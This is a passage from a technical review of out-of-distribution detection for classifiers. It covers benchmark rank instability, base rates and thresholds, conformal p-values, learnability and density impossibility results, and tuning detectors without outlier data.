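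The ranking also depends on how the network was trained. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet with different recipes. Up to the accuracy of the original recipe (76.2%), more accurate networks tended to have higher average AUROCs (rank correlation 0.38). Above that accuracy, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.08). The performance of SCALE and ReAct dropped the most on these more accurate networks, while GRAM's hardly changed. SCALE came first in every comparison in the table above, but those results are from a single ResNet-50 and may not hold for a network trained with a newer recipe.

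Vision-language models such as CLIP provide a test on less familiar data. Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared nine CLIP-based detectors on the usual ImageNet tests and on new ones. One of these, ImageNet-X, splits ImageNet into 500 ID classes and 500 outlier classes and puts close relatives on opposite sides. Dalmatians are ID, for example, and Great Pyrenees dogs are outliers. Other tests use photographs from wildlife cameras, with some species as outliers, and satellite images, with some types of building or land use as outliers. These are the AUROCs of four of the detectors:

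| Detector | Usual easier tests | Usual harder tests | ImageNet-X | Wildlife | Satellite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NegLabel | 0.948 | 0.704 | 0.722 | 0.787 | 0.537 |
| CLIPN | 0.938 | 0.825 | 0.771 | 0.616 | 0.559 |
| NegPrompt | 0.927 | 0.769 | 0.810 | 0.576 | 0.563 |
| MCM | 0.905 | 0.637 | 0.743 | 0.764 | 0.528 |

NegPrompt ranked first of nine detectors on ImageNet-X but last on the wildlife photographs, where NegLabel ranked first. NegLabel ranked eighth on ImageNet-X. Across all nine detectors, the published scores give a rank correlation of 0.85 between the easier and the harder of the usual tests, but only 0.22 between the easier tests and ImageNet-X, and 0.12 between the easier tests and the wildlife photographs. When Noda and colleagues added restyled and corrupted images to ImageNet-X, every AUROC fell but the ranking stayed much the same, with a correlation of 0.90.

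The new tests change the ID data as well as the outliers, so the outliers may not have caused all of the reordering. The satellite images were also hard for CLIP to classify. Accuracy on the ID classes never passed about 40%, and no detector's AUROC was higher than 0.564. The correlations are rough because they are based on only nine detectors. Still, someone choosing a detector for wildlife cameras would have learned almost nothing from the ranking on the usual, easier tests.

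Changing one property of the outliers can change how detectors rank. Anthony and colleagues tested 40 detectors on seven benchmarks of skin photographs, chest X-rays and industrial parts, and sorted 11,355 images by the colour of the foreign object in them. When the ink on skin photographs was red, like the lesions, the nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC of about 0.856, against 0.690 for DICE, a detector based on the classifier's confidence. When the ink was green, purple or black, the nearest-neighbour score's AUROC fell to 0.701 and DICE's rose slightly to 0.713. On the skin photographs overall, detectors that use the network's inner features lost 7.1 points on average when the colour differed from the lesions', and confidence-based detectors lost 1.5.

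Photographs with red ink might differ from the others in some further way, so the researchers digitally changed only the colour of the charts that appear beside some lesions. Turning red, orange and yellow charts black lowered the Mahalanobis AUROC from 0.967 to 0.938. Turning the other charts the colour of a lesion raised it from 0.954 to 0.961. Both changes are small.

With chest X-rays, the effect depended on what the classifier had learned. The classifier was trained to recognise enlarged hearts, which appear bright, and the outliers were X-rays with a small square added. AUROC was 6.3% lower for the darkest squares than for the brightest. After the classifier was trained on X-rays in which the hearts had been darkened, AUROC was 4.3% lower for the brightest squares than for the darkest.

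The best evidence for stable rankings comes from Galil and colleagues, who ranked networks instead of detectors. When they kept the confidence score fixed, the best networks at one difficulty level were mostly the best at the others, and one vision transformer led at all 11. The comparison is not entirely even, because each network had its own set of test classes and some had already trained on ImageNet-21K. The stability disappeared when they changed the score. Replacing the softmax score with ODIN improved the leading transformer's AUROC by 0.4% at the easiest level and 9% at the hardest, but some other networks got worse as the difficulty rose.

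### Rare outliers and the choice of threshold

Even a score that carried over perfectly could give a deployer the wrong impression, because AUROC does not depend on how common outliers are. If a share $\pi$ of inputs are outliers, and the detector has detection rate $d$ and false alarm rate $a$, then the share of its alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi)a}.$$

If a detector has a 90% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate, about 95% of its alarms are real in a test with equal numbers of outliers and ID inputs. If only one input in 1,000 is an outlier, about 1.8% of its alarms are real. Among 100,000 inputs, it flags 90 of the 100 outliers and 4,995 of the 99,900 ID inputs. For half of its alarms to be real at the same detection rate, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.09%.

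Whether this matters depends on what happens after an alarm. A laboratory might accept having a person check 5% of its images, but a car that handed control back to the driver on 5% of frames would be unusable.

The deployer also has to choose a threshold before knowing which outliers will arrive. In the CIFAR-10 test by Humblot-Renaux and colleagues, ODIN's threshold gave a 5% false alarm rate. At that threshold, ODIN missed 51% of the SVHN house numbers but only 4.3% of the Tiny ImageNet pictures and 11.4% of the LSUN scenes. At the same false alarm rate, SNGP, a detector that requires a specially designed network, missed 5.0% of the SVHN house numbers, 14.1% of the Tiny ImageNet pictures and 5.0% of the LSUN scenes. A separate threshold for each dataset would hide much of ODIN's problem with SVHN, because at the threshold where its miss and false alarm rates were equal on that dataset,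 both were 18.5%.

An evaluator can also choose the threshold on a separate outlier dataset. When its threshold was set on CIFAR-100 in the same way, ODIN missed only 17.0% of the SVHN house numbers, but its false alarm rate rose to 19.6%. ODIN's AUROC on SVHN is the same for all these thresholds.

They also proposed a new measure, AUTC, for detectors whose scores lie between 0 and 1. It averages the area under the curve of the false alarm rate against the threshold and the area under the same curve for the miss rate. Lower is better. Suppose a detector gives every ID input 0.4 and every outlier 0.6. Its AUROC is a perfect 1, and its AUTC is 0.4. If a second detector gives 0.1 and 0.9, its AUROC is also 1, but its AUTC is 0.1 because a much wider range of thresholds separates the ID inputs from the outliers.

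AUTC changes when someone rescales the scores, a serious weakness that Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge. Stretching the first detector's 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.1 and 0.9 would improve its AUTC without changing what it can detect. AUTC also gives misses and false alarms equal weight, although one may do more harm than the other. Reporting both error rates at one threshold, set without the test outliers, is simpler and closer to what a deployer needs.

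The false alarm rate may not hold on other images either. Evaluators normally measure it on ID images that closely match the training data, but in a factory, for example, a normal screw may arrive at a different angle. Khazaie, Wong and Sabokrou (2022) give this example in *Towards Realistic Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They added rotated, flipped, cropped and corrupted copies of the ID images to the test, which detectors were supposed to accept as normal. Most of these copies got higher outlier scores than the originals, and the AUROC of leading detectors fell sharply. They measure how well a detector tolerates harmless variation by the change in AUROC between the standard test and the extended one.

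### Detecting outliers or detecting errors

A deployer may care less about whether an input is an outlier than about whether the model's answer is wrong. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a monitor should be judged on how well it catches errors. They call the inputs that a model $f$ classifies correctly its scope:

$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\},$$

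where $\Omega(x)$ is the correct answer. An ideal monitor flags everything outside this scope. This avoids the dispute about what counts as out of distribution. For example, a brightened photograph is a problem only if the model gets it wrong. In one of their examples, a change in brightness lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy by about 13 points, but it was still right more than 80% of the time. A monitor that flagged every brightened image would mostly throw away correct answers.

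Models also make mistakes on ordinary ID inputs. Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector, which flags every outlier and nothing else, on two networks and 27 outlier datasets. The datasets contained new classes, altered images or adversarial attacks (images changed on purpose to cause errors). Even with new classes, where every answer on an outlier is wrong, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the model's errors in most cases. It missed a larger share with altered images and attacks.

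That 7% depends heavily on the mixture of inputs and would be far higher if outliers were rare. A classifier that is 95% accurate on ID inputs and always wrong on outliers makes 10,500 errors in a test with 10,000 of each, and a perfect OOD detector catches 95% of them. If only one input in 1,000 is an outlier, the classifier makes 4,995 errors on ID inputs for every 100 on outliers, and the perfect detector catches only 2% of all errors.

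The best monitor for detecting outliers can also differ from the best one for catching the model's errors. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors across 54 combinations of network and outlier dataset. Outside-the-Box, which flags inputs whose features fall outside boxes drawn around the training data, caught the largest share of the model's errors but not the largest share of outliers. Similarly, in the earlier comparison on ImageNet-OOD, Max-Logit was slightly better at finding new classes, while the softmax score was better at catching wrong answers of any kind.

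Error detection seems the better goal when the monitor is only meant to stop bad answers from being used. But OOD detection is still useful for finding new classes. If a wildlife camera photographs a species that the classifier has never learned, its owner may want to know that the species is new so that they can collect examples and add a class. An error detector is less useful for this because it could equally be flagging a blurry photo of a known species, such as a deer. Measuring error detection on outliers also requires someone to choose the outliers, so it does not solve the problem of predicting performance on others.

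### What the standard tests are still good for

Long and colleagues recommend keeping iNaturalist and Textures as basic checks because easy datasets can still expose a weak detector. However, the best detectors now score so close to 1 on these two datasets that the results can't separate strong methods.

They also suggest a way to find datasets with room for improvement. They train a linear classifier on the network's features to separate half of an outlier dataset from ID images, then measure its AUROC. On SSB-hard this gave 0.968, well above SCALE's 0.772, which they take as a sign that the features contain information that current detectors don't use. This probably overstates the room for improvement, because the classifier was trained on SSB-hard itself. In Lee and Kang's experiments, a similar fit scored 15.1 points lower on SSB-hard when trained on other datasets instead.

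Evaluators can also divide a test into levels of difficulty, so that a deployer can look at the level that suits the application. Galil and colleagues, who built such a test, suggest that the median level may be enough for an entertainment app, while a medical system should be judged on the hardest one. The test requires a large pool of labelled outlier classes, which the evaluator has to sort again for each combination of network and detection score. It also covers only the kinds of outlier in the pool, so grading ImageNet-21K by difficulty gives no information about satellite images.

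Testing for classifier errors as well as outliers takes even less work. Guérin and colleagues note that most existing outlier datasets already allow it, because the evaluator has the correct labels for the in-distribution images and can run the classifier on them.

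## What "unsupervised" means and what in-distribution data alone can show

Researchers often describe a detector as "unsupervised", which can sound as though nobody had to choose any outliers. The word has at least four meanings, and each removes a different kind of information:

| Setting | What it removes | What the researcher still has |
|---|---|---|
| No class labels | The class of each ID input | Training inputs known to be ID |
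| No outliers for fitting or tuning | Outlier samples, until the final test | ID inputs, often with class labels |
| Mixed training pool | The assurance that all training inputs are ID | Unlabelled inputs that may include outliers |
| No outlier labels at test time | The labels that mark test inputs as ID or outlier | A finished detector and unlabelled inputs |

A detector can be unsupervised in one sense and supervised in another. The basic Mahalanobis score, for example, uses class labels but no outliers. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses "unsupervised" to mean that the ID data have no class labels, and adds a footnote because readers might think the word refers to outlier data. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) uses it to mean that no labels separate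 normal inputs from outliers in the training data, whether the data are clean or mixed.

A clean training set helps because if some of the pet photographs were of foxes, a detector could learn to treat foxes as normal. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) contrasts detecting outliers using clean reference data with the older problem of finding them within a single dataset, where statisticians rely on modelling assumptions instead.

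Researchers usually test detectors on chosen outlier datasets, even when they develop them without class labels or tune them without outliers. Cohen, Abutbul and Hoshen (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Class Labels*, sorted unlabelled ID images into clusters, trained a network to predict each image's cluster, and scored new images by their distance to the nearest training image. They then tested CIFAR-10 detectors on CIFAR-100, SVHN and LSUN, and tested detectors for a 30-class subset of ImageNet on seven other datasets, including birds, flowers and food. Park and colleagues tuned their detector on ID data alone but also tested it on chosen outlier datasets.

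Cohen and colleagues' network detected outliers best after a particular round of training, but without outliers they had no good way to identify that round. They averaged the network's weights over several rounds instead. Choosing a detector's constants from ID data raises the same problem. Estimating its performance from the unlabelled inputs it receives in use is a separate problem.

### Two detectors that in-distribution data cannot tell apart

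An evaluator with only ID data can measure how often a detector raises false alarms, but not how often it detects outliers. For example, suppose the ID points lie on a plane and follow a standard two-dimensional Gaussian, so their coordinates $x$ and $y$ are independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Detector A flags a point if $|x| > 1.96$, and detector B flags it if $|y| > 1.96$. The outliers have the same spread as the ID points but a different centre.

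| Detector | ID points flagged | Outliers around (5, 0) flagged | Outliers around (0, 5) flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 99.9% | 5% |
| B | 5% | 5% | 99.9% |

Swapping $x$ and $y$ turns A into B and leaves the ID distribution unchanged. An evaluator therefore can't use an ID sample, however large, to choose between the two detectors. Which detector is better depends entirely on where the outliers are.

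Detector C uses both coordinates and flags any point more than 2.45 from the origin. It also gives 5% false alarms, and it catches about 99.6% of the outliers in either position. It does well because these outliers are far from the centre. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) describes outliers that C would mostly miss, made by moving ordinary Gaussian points onto the diagonal line $x = y$ while keeping each point's distance from the origin. ID points practically never lie on that line, yet C flags only 5% of these outliers because their distances have not changed.

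A fourth detector could flag points with $|x-y| < 0.089$. It also has a 5% false alarm rate, and it catches every outlier on the diagonal but almost none around (5, 0) or (0, 5). It would be a strange choice only because people already have an idea of what outliers look like. As Le Lan and Dinh point out, infinitely many regions contain 95% of a distribution.

### Conformal p-values

ID data are enough to control false alarms rigorously, even if nobody knows the distribution of the scores. The standard tool is the conformal p-value, which compares a new input's score with the scores of $n$ ID inputs that were kept out of training. With higher scores for more unusual inputs, the formula that Bates and colleagues use becomes

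$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : S(X_i) \ge S(x)\}}{n+1}.$$

For example, an engineer sets aside 19 pet photographs for this comparison, which is called calibration. If three of them score at least as high as a new image, its p-value is $4/20 = 0.2$. If none do, it is $1/20 = 0.05$. When the new image is itself an ordinary pet photograph, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking (ignoring ties), so it comes first only one time in 20. Flagging images with a p-value of 0.05 or less therefore gives a 5% false alarm rate. In general, for an ID input and any level $t$,

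$$P(p(X) \le t) \le t.$$

*ConfHit* (2026) summarizes the guarantee's two premises. First, the score must come from a training process that did not use the calibration inputs or the new input. Second, all these inputs must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy the second premise. Switching to a new camera would violate it, because later pet photographs would differ from the calibration photographs.

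The guarantee of valid p-values concerns ID inputs, so it holds even if the score detects outliers poorly. A detector that gave every image a random score would have valid p-values. So would detectors A and B, although with outliers around (0, 5), A would give a p-value of 0.05 or less to only 5% of them.

The false alarm guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets. With 19 photographs, about one engineer in seven would get a detector whose real false alarm rate was above 10%. With 999, the rate would usually be between 3.6% and 6.4%. Bates and colleagues therefore construct more conservative p-values, which are valid at every level at once for at least a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%. Using these p-values sometimes lowers the detection rate.

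When many inputs are tested together, their p-values share one calibration set, so they are not independent, and this can invalidate standard tests. Fisher's method, for example, combines p-values to test whether a batch contains any outliers. With a nominal error rate of 5% and three times as many test inputs as calibration inputs, its actual error rate approaches 20.5% as the samples grow.

However, Bates and colleagues proved that another standard method, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, still works on average. It limits the expected share of ID inputs among those flagged, which may matter more to the person checking the alarms than the false alarm rate does. To keep this share below $q$ in a batch of $m$ inputs, the procedure sorts the p-values and finds the largest $k$ for which

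$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{qk}{m},$$

where $p_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest. It then flags the $k$ inputs with the smallest p-values.

This provides some protection when outliers are rare, and it needs no outlier data. But the procedure can meet its guarantee by flagging nothing. In a batch of 1,000 inputs with $q = 0.1$, flagging a single input requires a p-value of 0.0001 or less, which is possible only with at least 9,999 calibration inputs. Flagging 50 requires the 50th smallest p-value to be at most 0.005, which could happen with as few as 199 calibration inputs.

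### Every detector has outliers it cannot catch

The Gaussian example involves only a few detectors. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath proved that the problem is general, under three premises:

- The detector judges each input separately, by a single score. It may use perfect knowledge of the ID distribution to compute the score.
- Different ID inputs can have the same score.
- Every distribution other than the ID distribution counts as a possible source of outliers.

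So for any such detector, some outlier distribution gives a detection rate equal to the false alarm rate at every threshold. The proof keeps the distribution of scores fixed and changes which inputs appear at each score. Suppose four pet photographs are equally common and have the same score. Replacing the other three with the first changes the distribution of inputs without changing the distribution of scores.

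The theorem only rules out a detector that works against every other distribution. Whether a particular detector misses anything important depends on its score. The outliers in the photograph example are all ordinary pictures of pets, so missing them would not matter to someone whose detector caught every fox and airplane. Detector A does miss something important, because it would still flag only 5% of the outliers if they moved from (0, 5) to (0, 100), where the ID distribution has practically no probability.

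A score based on the exact ID density avoids that failure. If the training distribution never produces the outliers, their density is zero, and ranking inputs by density separates them perfectly from ID inputs. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath think it is reasonable to assume that CIFAR-10 and SVHN don't overlap, since nobody would expect a distribution of animals and vehicles to produce a house number. If the two distributions overlap, no detector can separate them without error.

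In practice, though, a model has to estimate the density. Researchers had found that generative models (models trained to produce new images like their training data) gave SVHN images a higher density than CIFAR-10 images after training on CIFAR-10. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath attribute this to estimation error and show that a small error could be enough. For example, suppose there are a million equally likely ID images and 10,000 possible outliers. If a model wrongly spreads 1% of its probability evenly over the outliers, each outlier gets a probability of $10^{-6}$, compared with $0.99 \times 10^{-6}$ for each ID image. The model still produces ID images 99% of the time, but it ranks every outlier as more normal than every ID image.

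### Whether density is a meaningful measure of normality

Le Lan and Dinh argue that a perfect density model would not solve the problem either. They start from the principle that whether an object is an outlier should not depend on how a file encodes it. Re-saving a photograph in another format without losing information does not make the object in it any stranger. But density does depend on the encoding. If $z = f(x)$ is a reversible re-encoding of a single number, then

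$$p_Z(f(x)) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|f'(x)|},$$

so stretching a region lowers its density and compressing it raises the density.

Suppose a number between 0 and 1 records the brightness of a photograph. The density is 1.8 for dark photographs (below 0.5) and 0.2 for bright ones, so 90% of photographs are dark. Now someone re-encodes the images by stretching the dark half of the scale ninefold and compressing the bright half tenfold. The density becomes 0.2 for dark photographs and 2 for bright ones. Bright photographs are still 10% of the total, but a detector that flags low density would now flag the dark ones instead.

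Le Lan and Dinh proved two general versions of this. Both assume continuous inputs whose density is positive throughout a convex region (one with no holes or dents). First, for any continuous score that stays above some positive number, some reversible re-encoding makes the density equal that score, so density can be made to rank the inputs in almost any order. Second, in two or more dimensions, a re-encoding can swap the densities of any two points even if it has to leave the overall distribution unchanged. Training a network to turn images into a standard Gaussian therefore does not determine which images are normal.

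Cameras and image processing also involve arbitrary choices of scale, even though nobody in these tests re-encodes images to fool a detector. Le Lan and Dinh generated an image of near-black pixels with a few white ones. A person would call the white pixels unusual, but judged by exact density, the unusual pixels were those of one shade of dark grey. The white pixels all had practically the same colour, so their density was as high as that of the black ones.

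Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath reply that no re-encoding can give positive density to an image that the ID distribution never produces. Le Lan and Dinh answer that even faint random noise makes every image possible in principle, and they doubt that real datasets are completely separate. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath acknowledge that the assumption of separate distributions can't be tested. The noise argument seems weak for house numbers and animals, because noise that faint would leave house numbers so improbable that only an extreme re-encoding could reverse the ranking. The argument is stronger for near-OOD images. Both groups conclude that a researcher must state some assumption about the outliers.

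### When detection is learnable

Another group of results asks whether a learning algorithm could find a good detector if it had enough ID data. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, consider a set of possible worlds, each consisting of an ID distribution and an outlier distribution. The algorithm receives $n$ labelled ID examples from one of these worlds and chooses a classifier $h$ from a fixed collection $\mathcal{H}$, where each classifier either names an ID class or answers "outlier". Detection is learnable if some algorithm satisfies

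$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(h_n)\big] - \inf_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R(h) \le \epsilon(n), \qquad \epsilon(n) \to 0,$$

in every world in the set. Here $h_n$ is the classifier that the algorithm chooses, and $R$ is its expected loss on a mixture of ID inputs and outliers. With enough data, the algorithm must do almost as well as the best classifier available.

Detection is not learnable if any pair of in-distribution (ID) and outlier distributions is possible and the classifiers can separate ID inputs from outliers in more than one way. This is because the two distributions can overlap, and when the same input can come from either one, the best answer depends on how common outliers are, which cannot be learned from ID examples.

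Ruling out overlap does not remove the problem. Fang and colleagues proved that detection is still not learnable if

- the possible worlds are all those in which ID inputs and outliers never overlap,
- for every input, at least one available classifier would flag it,
- the collection of classifiers has a finite VC dimension, which is a limit on how many points they can divide in every possible way, and
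- there is no limit on how many different inputs a classifier can accept as ID.

Fang and colleagues also have positive results. For classifiers based on fully connected neural networks, detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers with 256 possible values each. That allows $256^{3072}$ images, so a guarantee that holds with enough data may be of no practical use. They also conclude that detection is learnable for far-OOD images that clearly differ from the ID images in both class and style.

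An extended version of the study, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), proves similar impossibility results for AUROC, so the difficulty goes beyond choosing a threshold.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, looked for restrictions that would make detection possible under two standards. Detection is uniformly learnable if the same number of training examples is enough to reach a given accuracy in every world. It is non-uniformly learnable if the algorithm always reaches that accuracy with enough examples, but nobody can say in advance how many it will need.

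| Restriction on the possible worlds | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| ID inputs and outliers never overlap | No | No |
| A gap wider than a known distance $\tau$ separates them | Yes | Yes, if the ID region has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and the ID or the outlier density is smooth to a known degree | Yes | Yes, if the ID region has a known maximum size |
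| No overlap, and the ID region is convex | Not in two or more dimensions | Not in two or more dimensions |
| No overlap, and the ID region is convex and has a density | Yes | No, even if the region has a known maximum size |

Ruling out overlap is not enough because any finite sample is consistent with infinitely many distributions. For example, an image that lies between two training images might be an ID image that has not appeared yet or an outlier, and the sample is equally consistent with both.

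Knowing that the gap between ID inputs and outliers is wider than some $\tau$ resolves this. Garov and Chaudhuri propose accepting an input only if it could not be an outlier in any world that fits the sample, which here means accepting everything within $\tau$ of a training example and flagging everything else. If the inputs are single numbers, the training examples are 1.0, 1.4 and 2.1, and $\tau$ is 0.5, the detector accepts values from 0.5 to 2.6. It never misses an outlier, but it raises false alarms, for example on an ID input at 3.0. These become rarer as training examples fill the ID region.

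This is essentially the nearest-neighbour detector with $k=1$, and its detection rate can be guaranteed without outlier samples. But the guarantee depends on knowing $\tau$. An engineer can measure the distances between ID inputs, but the distance to the nearest outlier depends on the outliers. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may do well because real data and the benchmarks have convenient properties of this kind. If so, a good benchmark score partly reflects the choice of outlier datasets.

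### What a classifier's features leave out

These theorems concern the inputs. Most detectors work with a trained classifier's features or outputs, which may lack the information that would reveal an outlier, as in Long and colleagues' model. Li and colleagues trained a network that recognised airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then used dogs as outliers. The network's features for dogs and cats overlapped almost completely, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537.

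Li and colleagues built an "oracle" to measure how much of a detector's error comes from missing information. They took features from four ImageNet networks and trained a linear classifier to separate ID images from a given outlier dataset (ImageNet-OOD, Textures or iNaturalist), then tested it on new images from both. A real detector would not have the outlier samples, so the oracle's AUROC serves as an estimate of the best possible score with those features. They call the remaining error irreducible and attribute it to "indistinguishable features".

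In a second experiment, Li and colleagues measured how much unhelpful features harm detection. The Mahalanobis distance adds up deviations in every direction, including many that do not separate the outliers. They ran a principal component analysis on ID and outlier features together to find the directions in which they vary most, then kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave the best AUROC. This improved the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 points on average. For the two vision transformers, it recovered nearly all of the difference between the ordinary score and the oracle.

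But the best directions depended on the outlier dataset. With one of the vision transformers, 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection on that dataset but made it significantly worse on Textures and iNaturalist. As in the two-detector problem, keeping only the direction that helps detect one set of outliers, like $x$ for outliers at (5, 0), means ignoring a direction that may be needed to detect others.

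"Irreducible" is too strong for what the oracle measures. The oracle is a linear classifier, and a more flexible one might find differences that it misses. This may not matter much, because in Lee and Kang's ImageNet experiments a small neural network fitted to all the features scored only 0.2 points higher than a linear fit. The oracle is also biased in the other direction because, like Long and colleagues' similar classifier, it was trained on the outlier dataset it was tested on.

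Confidence-based scores have a different problem because a classifier can be unsure about an ordinary image. Some ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so more than one label is correct. When Li and colleagues used only these photographs as in-distribution data, the AUROC against ImageNet-OOD was about 0.6. A classifier can also be confident about an outlier. Confidence-based detectors did about as well as guessing on the "striped" images in Textures.

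Larger networks and more pretraining data reduced these errors, but slowly. On ImageNet-OOD, indistinguishable features still accounted for more than 5 points of error in the largest network in the study, which was pretrained on images from across the internet. Li and colleagues conclude that using a classifier trained only on ID classes is the wrong approach to OOD detection. Their experiments support a narrower conclusion, that such a classifier is not guaranteed to detect new classes. It can still work well when its learned features separate the outliers, as they often do for far-OOD images.

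### Restricting the outliers

Most replies to the impossibility results give up the aim of detecting everything. If a researcher can state a distribution for the outliers, statistical theory gives the best possible score, which is the likelihood ratio

$$S(x) = \frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}.$$

For a given outlier distribution, no score has a higher detection rate at any given false alarm rate than the ratio of the in-distribution and outlier densities. Le Lan and Dinh's objection doesn't apply to this ratio, because re-encoding the inputs changes both densities by the same factor, which leaves the ratio unchanged.

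An example from Li and colleagues shows how detecting particular outliers differs from modelling the ID data well. The ID data are numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the outliers have mean 2 and the same standard deviation. A detector that uses the true ID density flags numbers far from 0 and has an AUROC of 0.855. The likelihood ratio ranks larger numbers as more outlying and has an AUROC of 0.921. If the outliers have mean −2 instead, the density score's AUROC is still 0.855, but that of the likelihood ratio designed for mean 2 falls to 0.079.

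Detectors that use only the ID density still rely on an assumption about the outliers, because ranking inputs by density is equivalent to ranking them by a likelihood ratio with outliers spread evenly over all possible inputs. For images, such outliers would look like coloured static. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, argue that using the likelihood ratio with an explicit stand-in for the outlier distribution is a principled method, not merely a patch for failed density models.

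Zhang, Xiao and colleagues applied this idea to text. They use a pretrained language model, which represents human language in general, as the stand-in for the outliers. They fine-tune a copy on the ID texts and divide the original model's probability for a text by the copy's. With newsgroup posts as ID data and short film reviews from the SST-2 dataset as outliers, the probability from Llama-7B alone had an AUROC of 0.008, and the ratio had 1.000. The 0.008 is probably due to length, since a text's probability is a product over its words, which tends to be higher for short texts. On longer reviews from IMDB, the ratio raised the AUROC from 0.755 to 1.000.

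This assumes the outliers are meaningful text, which is reasonable for many uses. The detector needed no samples of film reviews, but these AUROCs still measure its performance on outlier datasets the researchers chose. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath add that comparing likelihood ratios is useful only if researchers first agree on the family of outliers, since a ratio that detects some outliers better detects others worse.

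A researcher can also use examples to describe the outliers, by training a classifier with an extra class for "anything else". Li and colleagues tried this with keyboards and porcupines as the ID classes and cups and skyscrapers in the extra class. The classifier recognised bottles and cans as outliers, because they resemble cups. It did poorly on hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than cups or skyscrapers.

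## Tuning a detector without outlier data

Many detectors have at least one constant to set, such as the number of neighbours $k$ in the nearest-neighbour score. An engineer without outlier data needs some other way to judge which value is best. Researchers have tried several substitutes, and each replaces the missing data with an assumption:

| Substitute | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Images of random noise | Settings that separate photographs from static also work on real outliers |
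| Adversarially altered in-distribution (ID) images | Outliers resemble ID images with small changes that confuse the classifier |
| Held-out training classes | Real outliers differ from the training classes roughly as those classes differ from one another |
| Synthetic outliers made from ID features | Outliers have features like blended or noisy ID features |
| Accuracy on ID images | Networks that classify better also detect outliers better |
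| Results on past datasets | A detector that did well on similar data will do well again |
| A score with no constant | A formula fixed in advance suits the outliers |

### Noise and altered images

Noise is the simplest substitute for outlier data. Mondal and colleagues made noise images by drawing every pixel value from a bell curve centred on mid-grey, as earlier researchers had done when tuning ImageNet detectors. But noise may be too easy to distinguish from photographs. If a detector can do it at almost any setting, the test is little help in choosing between settings.

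Adversarial images are closer to real photographs. To make one, Mondal and colleagues shift each pixel of an ID image $x$ by a small amount $\epsilon$, in the direction that makes the classifier's answer worse:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x,y)\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the classifier's error on the correct label $y$. A photograph of a dog altered in this way still shows a dog, so a detector tuned to flag such images learns to detect the alteration. That may not help it detect a photograph of a fox.

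Each substitute also has its own setting, either the noise level or $\epsilon$. Mondal and colleagues tried three values of each. For each value, they tuned the detector, drew fresh samples and measured the AUROC again, then kept the value with the highest AUROC. This procedure needs no outliers, but it may select the noise that is easiest to detect rather than the noise that most resembles real outliers.

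### Holding out training classes

Mondal and colleagues' own method uses some of the training classes as outliers, as in a class-split test, but only for tuning. It has six steps:

1. Choose $M$ training classes at random and set them aside as simulated outliers.
2. Train a new copy of the network on the remaining classes.
3. Draw equal numbers of images from the kept and held-out classes, and measure how well the detector separates them with different constants.
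4. Repeat this for $N$ random choices of classes, with $S$ samples for each, and find the constants with the best average AUROC.
5. Do all of this for several values of $M$, draw fresh samples, and keep the $M$ with the best AUROC.
6. Use the resulting constants with the original network, which trained on every class.

If $\phi$ stands for the detector's constants and $f_i$ for the network trained on the $i$-th choice of classes, step 4 finds

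$$\phi_M^* = \arg\max_{\phi}\; \frac{1}{NS}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{S} \text{AUROC}\big(\phi;\, f_i,\, \text{sample}_{ij}\big).$$

Suppose a classifier recognises cats, dogs and horses. With horses held out, the best number of neighbours might be 10, but with dogs held out it might be 50. Averaging performance across both cases favours a number that works reasonably well in each, so the result depends less on which class the engineer leaves out.

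Holding out more classes (a larger $M$) gives a broader sample of possible outliers, but holding out too many produces networks that differ too much from the network in use. The constants have to work on that network, although the method never tests them on it.

The rule for choosing $M$ has a weakness. Each value of $M$ comes with its own simulated outliers, so the highest AUROC may simply indicate the easiest test. On ImageNet-200, the rule chose the number of classes with the lowest average AUROC on the real outlier datasets for three of the five detectors (tied for lowest in one case). The cost was small, about 0.9 points compared with the best option. (A point is again 0.01 of AUROC.)

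### How held-out classes compare with noise

Mondal and colleagues compared the three kinds of tuning data on five detectors: the nearest-neighbour score, ReAct, ASH, VRA and PLF. ReAct caps large feature values, and ASH removes small ones. VRA and PLF have more constants. VRA's constants control how it removes low feature values, raises middling ones and caps high ones. PLF's constants define a more general reshaping of the features in three straight segments.

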